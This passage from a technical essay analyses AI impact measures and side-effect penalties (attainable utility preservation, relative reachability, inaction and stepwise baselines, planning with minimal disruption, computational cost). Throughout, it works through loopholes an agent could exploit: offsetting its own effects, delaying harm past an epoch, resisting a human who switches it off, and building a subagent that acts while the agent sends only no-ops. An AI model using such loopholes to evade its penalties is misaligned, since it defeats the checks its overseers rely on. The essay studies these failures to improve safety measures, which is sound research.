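Each future task is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability of task i, and Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the goal. Vᵢ(s) is the attainable utility for task i, defined here as the expected value of γ^n, where n is the number of steps an optimal agent needs to reach the goal state from s.

D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in state s, and 1 − γ otherwise. This treats 1 − γ as the probability that the task stops at any step. With γ = 0.99, each earlier state has a weight of 0.01, so the method evaluates a course of action mainly by its final state. β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. In the experiments, β is the highest value tried that still lets the agent do its current task.

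In this basic form, the extra reward encourages the agent to interfere. If a human is about to eat some sushi, every future task that involves the sushi will soon become impossible, so the agent gains by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues define this incentive by setting the reward for the current task to zero. If some behaviour then earns more than the baseline, such as doing nothing, the extra reward gives the agent a reason to interfere that is unrelated to its task.

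They work this out for a world with two states, in which doing nothing leads irreversibly from the first state to the second, while another action keeps the agent in the first. From the first state the agent can reach both, so it earns more by staying there whenever:

F(first) > (1 − γ) · F(second)

With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless future tasks that need the second state are at least 100 times as likely as those that need the first.

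To remove this incentive, the software simulates a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. For each future task, it imagines the real agent and the reference agent both heading for the goal state, and it counts the task as complete only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the value is:

Vᵢ = γ^max(n, n′)

Taking the sushi no longer helps, because the reference agent never reaches a state with uneaten sushi and the value is 0 either way. The agent is still penalised for breaking the vase, because the reference agent could have used it and the real agent cannot. The agent gains nothing by becoming faster than the reference agent, because max(n, n′) is never less than n′. For the same reason, no behaviour can get more reward than doing nothing when there is no task, at least in a world without chance. In such a world, the incentives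 are the same as those of relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

Chance makes the comparison much harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where a human walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. A good agent would not interfere when this happens, and would not break the vase itself when it doesn't. Comparing with the average outcome can't produce both behaviors, so the reference agent has to face the same chance events as the real one. They say it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulation.

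A comparison that restarts at every step has less of this problem, because it begins from what has happened so far, including whether the human has come in. An old baseline can also be dangerous. In Turner's off-switch example, an agent that compared itself with an outdated forecast had a reason to resist the human who came to switch it off. The whole-course comparison has the same fault if its imagined world leaves out the human's unexpected decision.

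### The experiments on future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues run their experiments in gridworlds where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal or for each coin it collects. Sushi is the conveyor-belt restaurant again, but taking the dish now means a longer route to the goal. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. In Box, an agent taking the shortest path pushes a box into a corner permanently, while one taking a slightly longer path pushes it to the side. In Soko-coin, two or three boxes block the way to the same number of coins.

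The comparison includes an agent with no extra reward and one with a reversibility reward, which pays for remaining able to return to the starting state. The exact versions of the future-task method store every value, and the others estimate values with a small neural network. The figures are average numbers of interferences in Sushi and of side effects elsewhere, over the last 1,000 episodes of training:

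| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

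The reversibility reward fails in Box because the agent ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes, and cannot restore the starting state. Since it loses the reward either way, it takes the shortest path. The reward also fails in Soko-coin for the same reason, since collecting a coin is irreversible. The future-task agents can still lose reward if the box gets stuck, because some future tasks require a box that can move.

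The baseline matters only in Sushi, where it removes all of the interference in the exact version and almost all of it in the network version. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory. The network version still ran, but it left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

These results favor the future-task method over reversibility and support having a baseline, but they don't test whether the baseline should run from the beginning or restart at each step. No agent in the experiments uses the stepwise comparison, and no environment contains a delayed effect that the agent could repair. The case against partial-plan comparison therefore rests on the door example alone. That example follows directly from the definition of the penalty, so a simulation could only confirm the arithmetic. Experiments could, however, give some idea of how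 often real tasks have this structure.

### Putting the vase back

The inaction baseline can also fail, in a way that Krakovna and colleagues revisit. After an agent has earned its reward for rescuing the vase from the conveyor belt, it can cancel the penalty for the rescue by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

Relative reachability counts only lost abilities, yet it still penalizes a rescue. The future-task method helps explain why. Every possible state is a goal for some future task, including states in which the vase is broken. If the vase has already fallen, those states are easy to reach. After a rescue, an agent with one of those goals would first have to break the vase, which takes a few more steps and slightly lowers the value. Because the measure gives equal weight to broken and unbroken vases, it counts the rescue as a small loss.

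The door and the conveyor belt can be set side by side. Suppose, as before, that the wind's damage changes attainable utility by 0.6 and that the rescue changes it by 0.3:

| What the agent does | Does the owner want this? | Separate penalties | Comparison with never having acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Opens the door and closes it | Yes | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 |
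| Rescues the vase and keeps it safe | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | No | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 |

Separate penalties favour the right behaviour at the conveyor belt and the wrong behaviour at the door, while comparison with never having acted does the reverse. When the agent closes the door or returns the vase, it cancels an earlier effect of its own and brings the world back to where it would have been. A rule that discourages or encourages cancelling therefore does so in both cases, although only closing the door is desirable.

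Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the purpose of the task. The owner sent the agent to the conveyor belt to save the vase, so undoing the rescue would undo the task. The agent going to the shop opened the door only to get out, so it should undo any effects of the open door that the task does not need.

### Who decides which effects to keep

A penalty that measures only the size of each change does not distinguish a purpose from a by-product, so Krakovna and colleagues propose to take that information from the task reward. The agent at the conveyor belt puts the vase back because it was rewarded only once, when it rescued the vase, and loses no reward by returning it. If it instead earns a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact, it loses all later rewards by returning the vase to the belt. The designer can then use the inaction baseline, which gives the agent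 a reason to close the door, and rely on the reward to protect the vase.

They admit that a designer can't list everything an agent should not do. But a designer has to say what the agent should do anyway, and that includes saying which effects belong to the task. This still requires judging which effects are good, though it requires much less than a full account of human values.

It may not be small enough for tasks whose purpose is a later effect. Suppose the owner is ill, and the robot earns a reward for every minute in which a bottle of pills stands by the bed. If the robot had never acted, the owner would have stayed ill, so the recovery counts as a difference. The robot could keep its reward and lower its penalty by replacing the pills with sweets. To prevent this, the designer has to reward the recovery as well, and then perhaps whatever the owner does once they are well. Separate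 penalties avoid this problem because, once the owner has taken the pills, recovery is the default and interfering with it adds to the penalty.

Another repair restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. At the conveyor belt, the new baseline begins with the vase safely off the belt, so putting it back counts as a change. On the way to the shop, the agent gets no reward until the end, so the baseline still begins at the house with the door shut, and closing the door still reduces the penalty. The method handles both examples without changing the reward. It requires rewards that are rare and mark real progress, and the software has to simulate some waiting at each restart so that it doesn't miss delayed effects.

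The timing of the reward also matters. If the agent received its reward for stepping outside, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the agent would no longer have a reason to close it. The method treats the reward as a sign that everything done so far was intended, which will often be false.

Comparison with never having acted also makes the penalty depend on how long the agent has been running, because the imagined world has moved on by the same number of steps. This is a practical problem because standard learning methods assume that an agent's score depends on its present situation, not on how long it took to get there. A designer can remove the time dependence by picking a single state from the imagined run of inaction and using it for every comparison. With a complete model of the world, the designer can instead compute one penalty at the start by simulating the agent's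 behaviour and a run of no-ops, then comparing the two.

Even if the question of offsetting were settled, the measure would still ignore whether changes are good. Filan described an agent whose job is to warn people of natural disasters. If people would prevent a disaster once they knew about it, the warning changes the outcome as much as causing a disaster would. As far as he could tell, AUP would allow the warning only if it also allowed the agent to cause a disaster. Turner replied that saving humanity from disasters is a high-impact job, and that people would do better to use a low-impact agent as a technical adviser to help them build something suited to that job.

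Filan thought a measure could separate the two cases without any value judgement by aiming to keep the world much as it used to be. Turner doubted this, because keeping the world as it was may mean that nobody can change anything. To avoid that, the designer has to specify what is allowed to change and who is allowed to change it. Turner's argument is stronger, since the starting-state baseline also aims to keep the world as it was, and it led agents to take a hungry person's food.

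Turner later separated two purposes of impact measures: keeping a very capable agent from seeking power, and avoiding side effects in general. He thought the first, if it can be done cleanly at all, would not need a detailed account of what people value. He thought the second eventually would, because people do not regard running over pigeons and running over cats as equally bad, and because a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet hardly affects what the agent itself can do. The trade-off over offsetting matters mainly for the second purpose. A designer who cares only about power could accept an agent that leaves the door open if that agent also gains nothing by offsetting the effects of its earlier actions.

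### Counting changes in automated planning

The same choice between net and running totals also arises in research on automated planning. In classical planning, a program seeks a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal, usually at the lowest total cost. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026) add a second aim, to leave as much of the starting state as possible unchanged. They connect this aim with side effects by assuming that changes the goal does not mention are undesirable and arise because people have not fully specified what they want. Klassen and colleagues (2022) had already minimized such changes, but without considering the plan's cost.

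A state is a list of facts that are true, such as "the truck is at C". The disruption of a plan is the number of facts that differ between the starting state and the final state. In one example, a truck at C has to take a green package from C to A and a blue one from B to C. It can fetch the blue package first and finish at A, or deliver the green one first and finish back at C. Both plans take the same number of actions. The first has a disruption of 6, because three facts become false and three become true. The second has a disruption of 4, because the truck is back where it started.

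The planner then minimizes a combined total:

total = cost of the actions + ω × disruption

Pozanco and colleagues compute this in two ways. The "lazy" method checks every fact after the plan has reached its goal, so it counts net changes exactly. The "eager" method increases each action's cost for every fact that the action moves away from its starting value. This guides the planner earlier but can overcount. In a small worked example, the net disruption is 3 but the eager count is 5, because two actions delete the same fact, and another fact disappears and then returns.

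The lazy method corresponds to whole-plan comparison. The eager method is closer to Turner's separate penalties, except that it adds no penalty when an action restores a fact to its starting value. The earlier penalty still remains, so an agent under this rule would have no reason to close the door, though it would not be penalized again for doing so.

Both methods were tested on 1,847 standard planning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. An ordinary planner, which considered only cost, solved 948 of them. With ω = 1, the eager method solved 893 and the lazy method only 123. On the problems that every method could solve, the lazy method often took 10 to 100,000 times as long as the ordinary planner.

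In most cases the lowest-cost plan was already among the least disruptive. With the heaviest weight on disruption, the lazy method found a less disruptive plan than the ordinary planner in 46 of 123 problems, and never a more disruptive one. The eager method improved on the ordinary plan in 154 of 828 problems but did worse in 11 because it overcounts. When low cost and low disruption conflict, the planner can trade one for the other. In one satellite problem, the ordinary plan had a cost of 9 and changed eight facts, while the lazy method with the heaviest weight found a plan with a cost of 12 that changed three.

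Classical planning largely escapes the trade-off between the door and the conveyor belt. The goal is a condition on the final state, so a plan that rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt has not reached its goal. Krakovna and colleagues get the same protection by rewarding every state in which the vase is intact. In a classical planning problem, nothing changes unless the planner acts, so wind can't blow through the open door and a dog can't walk into a stationary agent. The starting state is therefore also the state that would have resulted if the planner had done nothing.

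The planner also treats every fact as equally worth preserving, so a moved truck counts as much as a broken vase. Pozanco and colleagues would like to let users specify how much each fact matters, either by weighting it or by supplying example plans that reflect their preferences.

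## What the agent is imagined doing after the action

Partial-plan comparison branches at every action and fills the time after each branch with no-ops. A designer can accept the branching and still object to the no-ops, because many ordinary actions are safe only if the agent does something sensible next.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that jumps. The simulated agent can leave the ground but can't prepare to land, so the penalty for jumping includes any damage from its uncontrolled landing. They accept no-ops in the branch without the action, but want researchers to develop other continuations for the branch with the action, such as following the agent's current policy.

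Suppose the robot has legs and jumps down from a kitchen step next to the table with the vase. If it bends its knees, it lands safely. If it doesn't, it falls against the table and breaks the vase, and attainable utility for the flower goal drops from 0.6 to 0. If the penalty is calculated assuming only no-ops after each action, the jump is penalized by 0.6. Once the robot is in the air, the vase will break by default, so bending its knees raises attainable utility from 0 to 0.6 and is penalized by another 0.6. The total penalty is 1.2, even though the jump harms nothing.

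An agent that opens the front door and closes it behind itself gets the same double penalty. But that agent could first fit a spring to the door so that it closes by itself, whereas a jumping robot can't complete its landing in advance. Turner uses no-ops because someone may switch the agent off at any moment. For the jumping robot, this reason applies only while it is in mid-air, which lasts less than a second.

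In a moving car, the danger lasts for the whole journey. Lindner and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a highway will probably crash, and that an agent taking over a moving car from a human is in this position from its first step. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. Imagining no-ops after the action then makes some penalties too high and others too low. Every turn of the wheel prevents a crash, so AUP penalizes every turn. Spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty, because the car soon crashes in both branches.

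### Three ways to fill the time

Compare the jump with an errand in which the robot walks to the vase, puts it on the running washing machine and leaves it there to fall. The software could continue the simulation with no-ops, with the robot's own policy, or with a safe default that an expert has written. Here the default is to finish any movement safely and then stand still, and it also replaces the no-op that stands in for the action. The robot's own policy appears twice in the table, because the designer can use it in one branch or in both:

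| What the robot does in the simulation | Jump | Bend knees | Walk to vase | Put vase on machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops in both branches | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Own policy after the action, no-ops in the other branch | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Own policy in both branches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe default in both branches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Imagining only no-ops after an action means counting everything that would happen if the agent then stopped as an effect of that action. This works for the vase on the machine but fails for the jump. When stopping would cause a disaster, it also hides any harm, like the spilled coffee, that would make no difference after the disaster.

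Lindner and colleagues' suggestion, in the second row, removes the penalty for the jump. Bending the knees is still penalized by 0.6, because the robot in the other branch still falls. The suggestion also adds a penalty for walking to the vase, because the simulated robot goes on to put the vase on the machine. If ten harmless steps came first, each of them would be penalized by 0.6 as well. The comparison is now between the whole remaining plan and doing nothing, so it no longer isolates one action. Turner had rejected comparing the whole plan with doing nothing as dynamically inconsistent.

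If the robot follows its own policy in both branches, the penalties disappear, including the warranted one. The branch without the action differs only by a one-step pause, after which the robot puts the vase on the machine anyway. The one-step penalty failed to detect the disabled off-switch for much the same reason.

The safe default gives the right answer in all four columns, but only because the expert chose it well. If the default also included taking fragile things off moving machines, the simulated robot would rescue the vase, and putting it there would incur no penalty even though the real robot leaves it to fall. The penalty misses any damage that the default would repair or cause.

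Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and is not always feasible, and they consider the problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but they note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Another idea is to train a deliberately limited policy that captures what normally happens and use it as the default. A written default seems the best of the three continuations for a machine with one job, such as a car that can pull over. But an expert writing one for an agent that may be given any task would have to foresee most of the situations that the impact penalty was supposed to cover.

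### A policy that sets its own penalty

Using the current policy also makes training circular. The penalty depends on the policy, the score depends on the penalty, and training changes the policy to improve the score.

Suppose the robot can save time worth 0.1 by walking straight through the vase, and the software uses the robot's own policy in both branches. If the robot is careful, then in the branch without the action it pauses and walks round the vase. Breaking the vase therefore brings a penalty of 0.6, and the robot stays careful. If the robot is careless, it pauses in that branch and then walks through the vase. Breaking the vase then brings no penalty, so the robot gains 0.1 and stays careless. AUP even gives the careless robot a penalty of 0.6 if it walks round the vase for once, because its own policy would have broken the vase. The same formula can therefore keep either robot as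 it is, depending on how training began.

No-ops in the branch without the action prevent this, because the vase is always whole in that branch. A milder problem is that the robot may learn never to jump before it has learned to land. Early in training, the policy is close to random and would not bend the robot's knees, so jumping looks as dangerous as it does with no-ops. The one-step learner of Turner and colleagues avoids this dependence on the current policy because its auxiliary Q-values describe an optimal agent. Their proof that the estimates converge therefore does not carry over to a penalty based on the current policy.

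A designer can freeze a copy of the policy, use it for the simulations while a new version trains, and then replace the copy. The penalty stays fixed during each round of training, but if the copy is careless, the agent still gets no penalty for breaking vases. The safest first copy does nothing, which makes the first round the same as Turner's comparison.

### Choosing a policy for a fixed window

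Naiff and Goel discuss an intermediate scheme in which the agent chooses a policy for a fixed period instead of a single action. At nine o'clock, for example, the robot chooses what to do for the next ten minutes. The software predicts the state of the kitchen at ten past nine and compares it with the predicted state after ten minutes of no-ops. Jumping and landing fall within one window, as do opening and closing the door, so neither pair of actions incurs a penalty. A one-step window gives the stepwise baseline, and a window as long as the task gives the inaction baseline.

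Within a window, the robot again has an incentive to offset its own actions. If it rescues the vase from the conveyor belt at 9:02, collects its reward and puts the vase back at 9:04, the penalty is 0 once the vase has broken in both branches, whereas keeping the vase safe incurs a penalty of 0.3. If the robot waits until 9:12 to put the vase back, a new window has begun with the vase safe, and returning it incurs a penalty of 0.3. The penalty also misses effects that appear after the window in which the robot caused them. If the robot puts a vase on the washing machine at 9:05, the vase is still whole at 9:10, and the next window starts with it already on the machine in both branches. The robot therefore receives no penalty when the vase falls at 9:15.

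Naiff and Goel think the compromise may be worthwhile, because people want an agent to undo the temporary disruption that a task requires. They suspect that even unwanted offsetting does limited harm if it happens quickly. Undoing old changes is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. This is a good argument for short windows in general, but it doesn't help with the rescued vase, because breaking it soon after the rescue does as much damage as breaking it years later.

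The late effects are easier to handle. The software can add a period of no-ops after the window before measuring, which would reveal both the falling vase and a door the robot has left open. The robot must also keep to its original window. If it replans every minute and starts a new ten-minute window each time, the latest window soon begins with the door already open, and the robot has no reason to close it.

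An agent that learns from a score at every step needs the penalty in instalments. One measure in Naiff and Goel's review would suit this purpose. At each step it adds

γ · d(sₜ₊₁ ; bₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ ; bₜ)

to the penalty, where d is the distance from the baseline. If the run starts at the baseline, the discounted sum after T steps is γ^T · d(s_T ; b_T), because everything in between cancels. Opening the door costs something, closing it earns that back apart from discounting, and only the final distance remains in the total.

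### When to measure

Turner compares the branches at two moments, straight after the action and at the end of the plan. Krakovna and colleagues note that comparing the branches at a single later step is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. They instead compare the two branches at every step of the wait. For each source of value x, such as one auxiliary goal, they define the rollout value of a state s:

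RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ over k ≥ 0 of γ^k · Vₓ(s after k no-ops)

Vₓ is attainable utility for x, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The rollout value is thus an average of attainable utility over the whole wait, with later steps counting for less. The measure of difference between the actual state s and the baseline b is:

d(s ; b) = Σ over x of wₓ · f( RVₓ(b) − RVₓ(s) )

The weights wₓ add up to 1. The function f is either the absolute value, as in AUP, or max( · , 0), which counts only losses. In a deterministic environment, the software can compute RVₓ by working backwards through the no-ops, because the definition implies RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Vₓ(s) + γ · RVₓ(s after one no-op).

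Suppose a vase falls ten steps after the robot puts it on the machine, and a borrowed processor raises attainable utility by 0.2 for ten steps. With one auxiliary goal and the absolute value, the two methods give:

| Action | Turner's larger penalty | Rollout values, γ = 0.9 | Rollout values, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Put the vase on the machine | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
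| Borrow the processor | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The rollout method covers immediate and delayed effects with one figure, but that figure depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Distant harm looks small when γ is low, as do brief gains in power when it is high. The sum has no last step, but in practice γ limits how far ahead effects count. With γ = 0.9, a harm 50 steps away keeps only about 0.5% of its weight.

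Opposite effects can also cancel, because the formula averages over time before f takes the absolute value. Suppose the robot puts the vase beside the flowers on top of the washing machine. For ten steps the flower goal is easier, so attainable utility is 0.2 higher. Then the vase falls, and attainable utility is permanently 0.37 lower. With γ = 0.9, the gain adds 0.130 to the average and the loss subtracts 0.129, so the penalty is almost 0. Turner's larger penalty is 0.37. A designer who prefers rollouts could take the absolute difference at each step and then average, which gives about 0.26.

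Krakovna and colleagues used these rollouts in their gridworlds, and agents with the stepwise baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility did well in all three main tests. These results are little evidence about delayed harm, because an agent with no penalty already achieved 98% of the best performance in the conveyor-belt test, and the harm in the box test happens immediately. They did not run the rollouts in the off-switch test because their step-by-step calculation assumed a deterministic environment.

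Waiting longer is not always better, because small differences have more time to grow. Lindner and colleagues describe worlds so sensitive that ordinary movements lead to very different outcomes. If λ is high, an agent in such a world does nothing, and if λ is low enough to let it move, it can also do serious damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing two predicted courses of events. Turner's formula already does part of this. If walking across the kitchen changes next year's weather unpredictably, the average attainable utility is much the same in both branches.

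Averaging does not remove every small difference. Turner expects most actions to shift the chance of a shutdown slightly over a long epoch. If an action raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points, and attainable utility would otherwise be 0.5, the long-term penalty is 0.0005. If making the reference paperclip has an immediate penalty of 0.0001, the action uses five units of the budget through its effect on shutdown alone. Turner hoped this sensitivity to shutdown would make agents avoid whatever people might disapprove of, but he also listed the noise as an open problem.

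### After the last measurement

In the 2018 proposal, the wait gets shorter as the epoch goes on. Suppose the epoch ends at 9:30 and a vase on the machine always falls after ten minutes:

| Robot puts the vase on the machine | Vase falls | Vase at 9:30 | Turner's long-term penalty | Rollout values, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 9:15 | Broken | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 9:19 | 9:29 | Broken | 0.6 | 0.54 |
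| 9:21 | 9:31 | Whole | 0 | 0.54 |

A two-minute difference in timing removes the whole penalty. The coming fall doesn't lower attainable utility at 9:30, because an agent that wanted the vase could still take it down. At 9:30 a new epoch begins and the record of past penalties resets to zero. The vase then falls at 9:31 in both branches of every new comparison, so the fall adds no penalty. The rollout method has no epochs, so its result doesn't depend on the clock time.

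Turner considered letting the agent always plan a fixed distance ahead, which would remove the last minute. He thought this would make the agent dynamically inconsistent, presumably because each new step would postpone the measurement. He also suggested that people could discourage late actions by committing in advance to shut down any agent that starts acting after a long idle period. He left open how far designers could trust this approach.

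An agent could also deliberately build something that delays an effect until the epoch is over. Turner relied on his extra rule to prevent this, since a delaying device brings the agent no closer to its own goal than doing nothing would. But another participant in the discussion of AUP pointed out that in a fully predictable world, if a plan works just as well later, starting it now does not improve the agent's prospects either. The rule then forbids every step until the last moment at which the plan can still succeed. Turner agreed but did not expect such worlds to be common. In those worlds, the rule delays the agent's actions until the part of the epoch that the long-term penalty covers least.

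### Actions that change what doing nothing does

All these comparisons treat the no-op as an absence of influence. Formally, though, it is only a command, and its effect depends on the machinery that receives it. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2017 proposal for low-impact systems with Levinstein, made this point with a device he called a scrambler.

In the kitchen example, the scrambler is a box between the robot's software and its motors. Once the robot switches it on, it swaps each command for another by a fixed rule that depends on the history. The command to do nothing might now lift an arm, and a minute later it might turn a wheel. The robot knows the rule, so it can still look up which command will keep it still. But the software that calculates the penalty simulates the robot repeatedly sending the original no-op, and the simulated robot thrashes about and breaks the vase. Switching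 on the scrambler therefore has a large penalty even though it changes nothing outside the robot. Armstrong compared the scrambling to translating the robot's actions into another language.

Turner thought a large penalty was appropriate because the scrambler interferes with the agent's ability to do nothing later. Armstrong replied that the agent could still do nothing in the ordinary sense, and that the penalty no longer captured that sense. Turner answered that this confused what people mean by doing nothing with what they have programmed. The no-op is one privileged command, and the scrambler stops the agent from following the programmed plan of inaction. If the scrambler swapped only the other commands, the penalty would be about 0.

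Armstrong accepted this point. He still thought the example showed that AUP measures something slightly different from impact, but he did not expect this to cause bad behaviour, except perhaps if someone blackmailed the agent by threatening to switch the scrambler on. That seems fair, because the mistake makes the agent too cautious. A designer could also avoid the mistake by defining the no-op in terms of its effect. Krakovna and colleagues assume the no-op is equivalent to switching the agent off for one step, and a robot that is off sends no commands for the scrambler to exchange.

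### A helper that works while the agent waits

In the opposite and more dangerous case, an agent could arrange for a great deal to happen while it sends only no-ops. Armstrong's main example is a subagent, a second agent that the first one builds to pursue its goal.

Armstrong first used this argument against the 2018 formula. In his example, a robot can build a helper that earns the robot's reward by any means, while making sure that the robot's camera shows exactly what it would have shown otherwise. The robot can also press a button that does nothing. Turner's auxiliary goals score only actions and observations, and the later observations are identical in the two cases. So for every goal u, there is a twin goal that scores building the helper as u scores pressing the button, and vice versa. The twin needs a program of about the same length, so it has about the same weight. Whatever u adds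 to the penalty for the helper, its twin adds to the penalty for the button, so the two total penalties are roughly equal. Armstrong concluded that the auxiliary goals should refer to facts about the world, as in his earlier proposal.

Turner replied that he had already listed this trick and that his extra rule forbids it, because some steps in setting up the false camera images do not help the robot's goal. If the designer treats the whole construction as one action, a stricter version of the rule lets the robot choose only between doing nothing and the best action for its goal. Building the false images is not the best action because it wastes resources, and the ordinary penalty rules out whichever action is best.

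Armstrong doubted that such a rule could separate a helper from honest caution, because a robot that avoids crushing a baby while making coffee also takes steps that reduce how much coffee it makes. Turner replied that a step can be less than optimal and still be better than doing nothing, as making one paperclip is. Armstrong then imagined a paperclip machine that prompts the agent to confirm that it wants no more paperclips, even though the agent would prefer a larger output. If the machine makes nothing until the agent answers, confirming is better than doing nothing and so passes Turner's test. This weakens Armstrong's example, but neither of them showed that the rule works for every kind of helper.

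Armstrong's other argument, in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, needs no false images and applies to the stepwise baseline without any waiting. The robot builds a helper in a single action and from then on sends only no-ops. At each later step, the baseline is the state that would have followed a no-op, which is the action the robot actually took. In a world without chance, the actual state and the baseline are therefore identical, so every measure of difference gives 0, even one based on billions of facts about the world. The helper can then act without penalty as long as the robot can keep sending no-ops. The trick fails with the inaction baseline and a measure based on facts about the world, because the baseline world never contained a helper.

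A commenter there replied that a stepwise baseline without waiting misses all delayed effects, with or without helpers. If the software adds no-ops to both branches, the penalty for building the helper includes what the helper then does. Armstrong agreed that this turns the comparison into an inaction baseline that starts when the robot builds the helper. However, the restriction also changes. If an auxiliary goal rewards the robot itself for reaching a red button, AUP would normally penalize the robot for gaining the ability to teleport, since that makes the button easier to reach. But a helper can gain the same ability without affecting what the robot itself can do. Naiff and Goel report that penalties on gaining abilities have this gap and that penalties on losing abilities do not.

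The commenter suggested adding an auxiliary goal that rewards reaching any state except the one just before the robot builds the helper. If nothing else moves, only the branch with the helper earns this reward, and the difference shows up in the penalty. Stuart Armstrong objected that this requires defining a subagent, which he thought might be impossible. The commenter answered that the designer needs to identify only the starting state. That is correct, but the goal works only where nothing changes by default. In a kitchen with a clock, the state changes every minute in both branches, so both earn the reward.

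Armstrong also pointed out that the penalty for building the helper has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job directly, since the designer will have set λ low enough for the agent to do something. The commenter saw that the winding road makes this worse. Suppose a journey has twenty bends, and each turn of the wheel is penalized 0.6 because it prevents a crash, so the turns alone add up to a penalty of 12. If the robot instead builds a driver with one command and then does nothing, the car arrives safely in the simulation, and the penalty covers only the difference between a car that has arrived and one that never left. Assuming no-ops after the action therefore encourages the agent to hand control to something that people may find harder to stop.

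A safe default removes the repeated penalty for steering, but the designer has to use it consistently. Suppose the default is to tidy the kitchen, and the software uses it to fill the wait but keeps the no-op as the substitute for each action. The robot builds a helper that stays idle while the robot tidies and starts work when the robot stands still. In the simulation the robot tidies and the helper stays idle, so the penalty for building it is almost 0. In reality the robot then stands still, and the helper works without restriction. Each of the robot's actions is now a no-op, the same as its substitute, so the two branches are identical and the penalty is 0. Armstrong therefore recommends using the same policy for the substitute action and for the wait. The robot can then avoid later penalties only by tidying, which keeps the helper idle. A frozen copy of an old policy has the same weakness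 if the software uses it only to fill the wait, because the helper's behavior can depend on anything the robot has since stopped doing.

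## What the comparison costs to compute

Turner's comparison requires simulating two futures for each action. A planner repeats this for every action in every plan it considers, so the number of simulations grows quickly. The counts and the backward method below follow from the definition of the penalty, but Turner did not publish them.

### The layers of work

The planner first lists candidate plans and splits each one into partial plans. It then follows each partial plan through the observations the agent might receive while waiting. At the end of every such history, it calculates attainable utility for each auxiliary goal. The total is therefore a product:

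work = plans × partial plans per plan × possible courses of observations × goals × cost of one attainable utility

The last factor can be as large as the first, because finding attainable utility from scratch is itself a planning problem. With five actions, a horizon of ten steps and no chance events, the software would have to try 5^10 = 9,765,625 action sequences from every endpoint. The horizon in the 2018 proposal covers at least one epoch. If an epoch is 100 years, it contains about 53 million one-minute steps, and the number of action sequences of that length has about 37 million digits.

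No computer can exactly evaluate the 2018 ideal, the sum over every computable goal, because software cannot always determine which programs belong in the sum. A program counts as a goal only if it returns a score for every history, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. The software could drop every program that had not finished within an hour, but this could exclude a short program that takes two hours and has a large weight. The infinite number of goals is a lesser problem, because very long programs have so little weight that the software could ignore them.

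Turner asked that an impact measure be computable, or at least that a sensible computable approximation be apparent. He thought AUP probably met this modest requirement, and he was encouraged that learned Q-values recovered some of the good behaviour. But he admitted that he didn't know how to make the measure tractable while keeping the other properties he wanted.

### Sharing branches

A plan of L actions needs L + 1 histories. Each comparison uses two, one that stops just before an action and one that stops just after it, and the history that stops just after one action is also the history that stops just before the next. The door plan needs four histories, and a plan of 20 actions needs 21 instead of the 40 it would need without this overlap.

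This saving requires all the branches to end at the same moment. If the designer instead measures ten steps after each action, the branch in which the agent opens the door and waits ends one step too early to serve as the baseline for walking. The software can extend that simulation by one step, but it must recalculate attainable utility at the new endpoint.

Different plans share branches too. Two plans that both begin with opening the door and walking have their first three partial plans in common. Every partial plan is also a complete plan whose last actions are no-ops, so a planner that considers all plans of a given length has already simulated every partial plan it needs.

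Take a world without chance, with five actions, plans of ten steps and 30 auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues used the same numbers of actions and goals in their gridworlds, though their planners looked nine steps ahead. Suppose also that the software has already stored the attainable utility of every state, so that each value costs only one look-up:

| How the software organises the work | Histories to evaluate | Look-ups for 30 goals |
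|---|---|---|
| Two histories for every action of every plan | 195,312,500 | 5.9 billion |
| Eleven histories for every plan | 107,421,875 | 3.2 billion |
| Each distinct history once | 9,765,625 | 293 million |

Computing the immediate penalty also requires attainable utility at the intermediate points, which adds about 73 million look-ups. An ordinary computer can manage that. But with plans of 15 steps, the 293 million look-ups for the long-term penalty become 916 billion. And if the software has no stored values and must search ten steps ahead from every endpoint, it has to score about 95 trillion futures for each of 30 goals, even with ten-step plans.

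A planner can avoid most of this computation by considering only some of the plans. With 1,000 promising candidates, it needs at most 11,000 histories and 330,000 look-ups. However, the candidates may not include the best cautious plan.

### What chance adds

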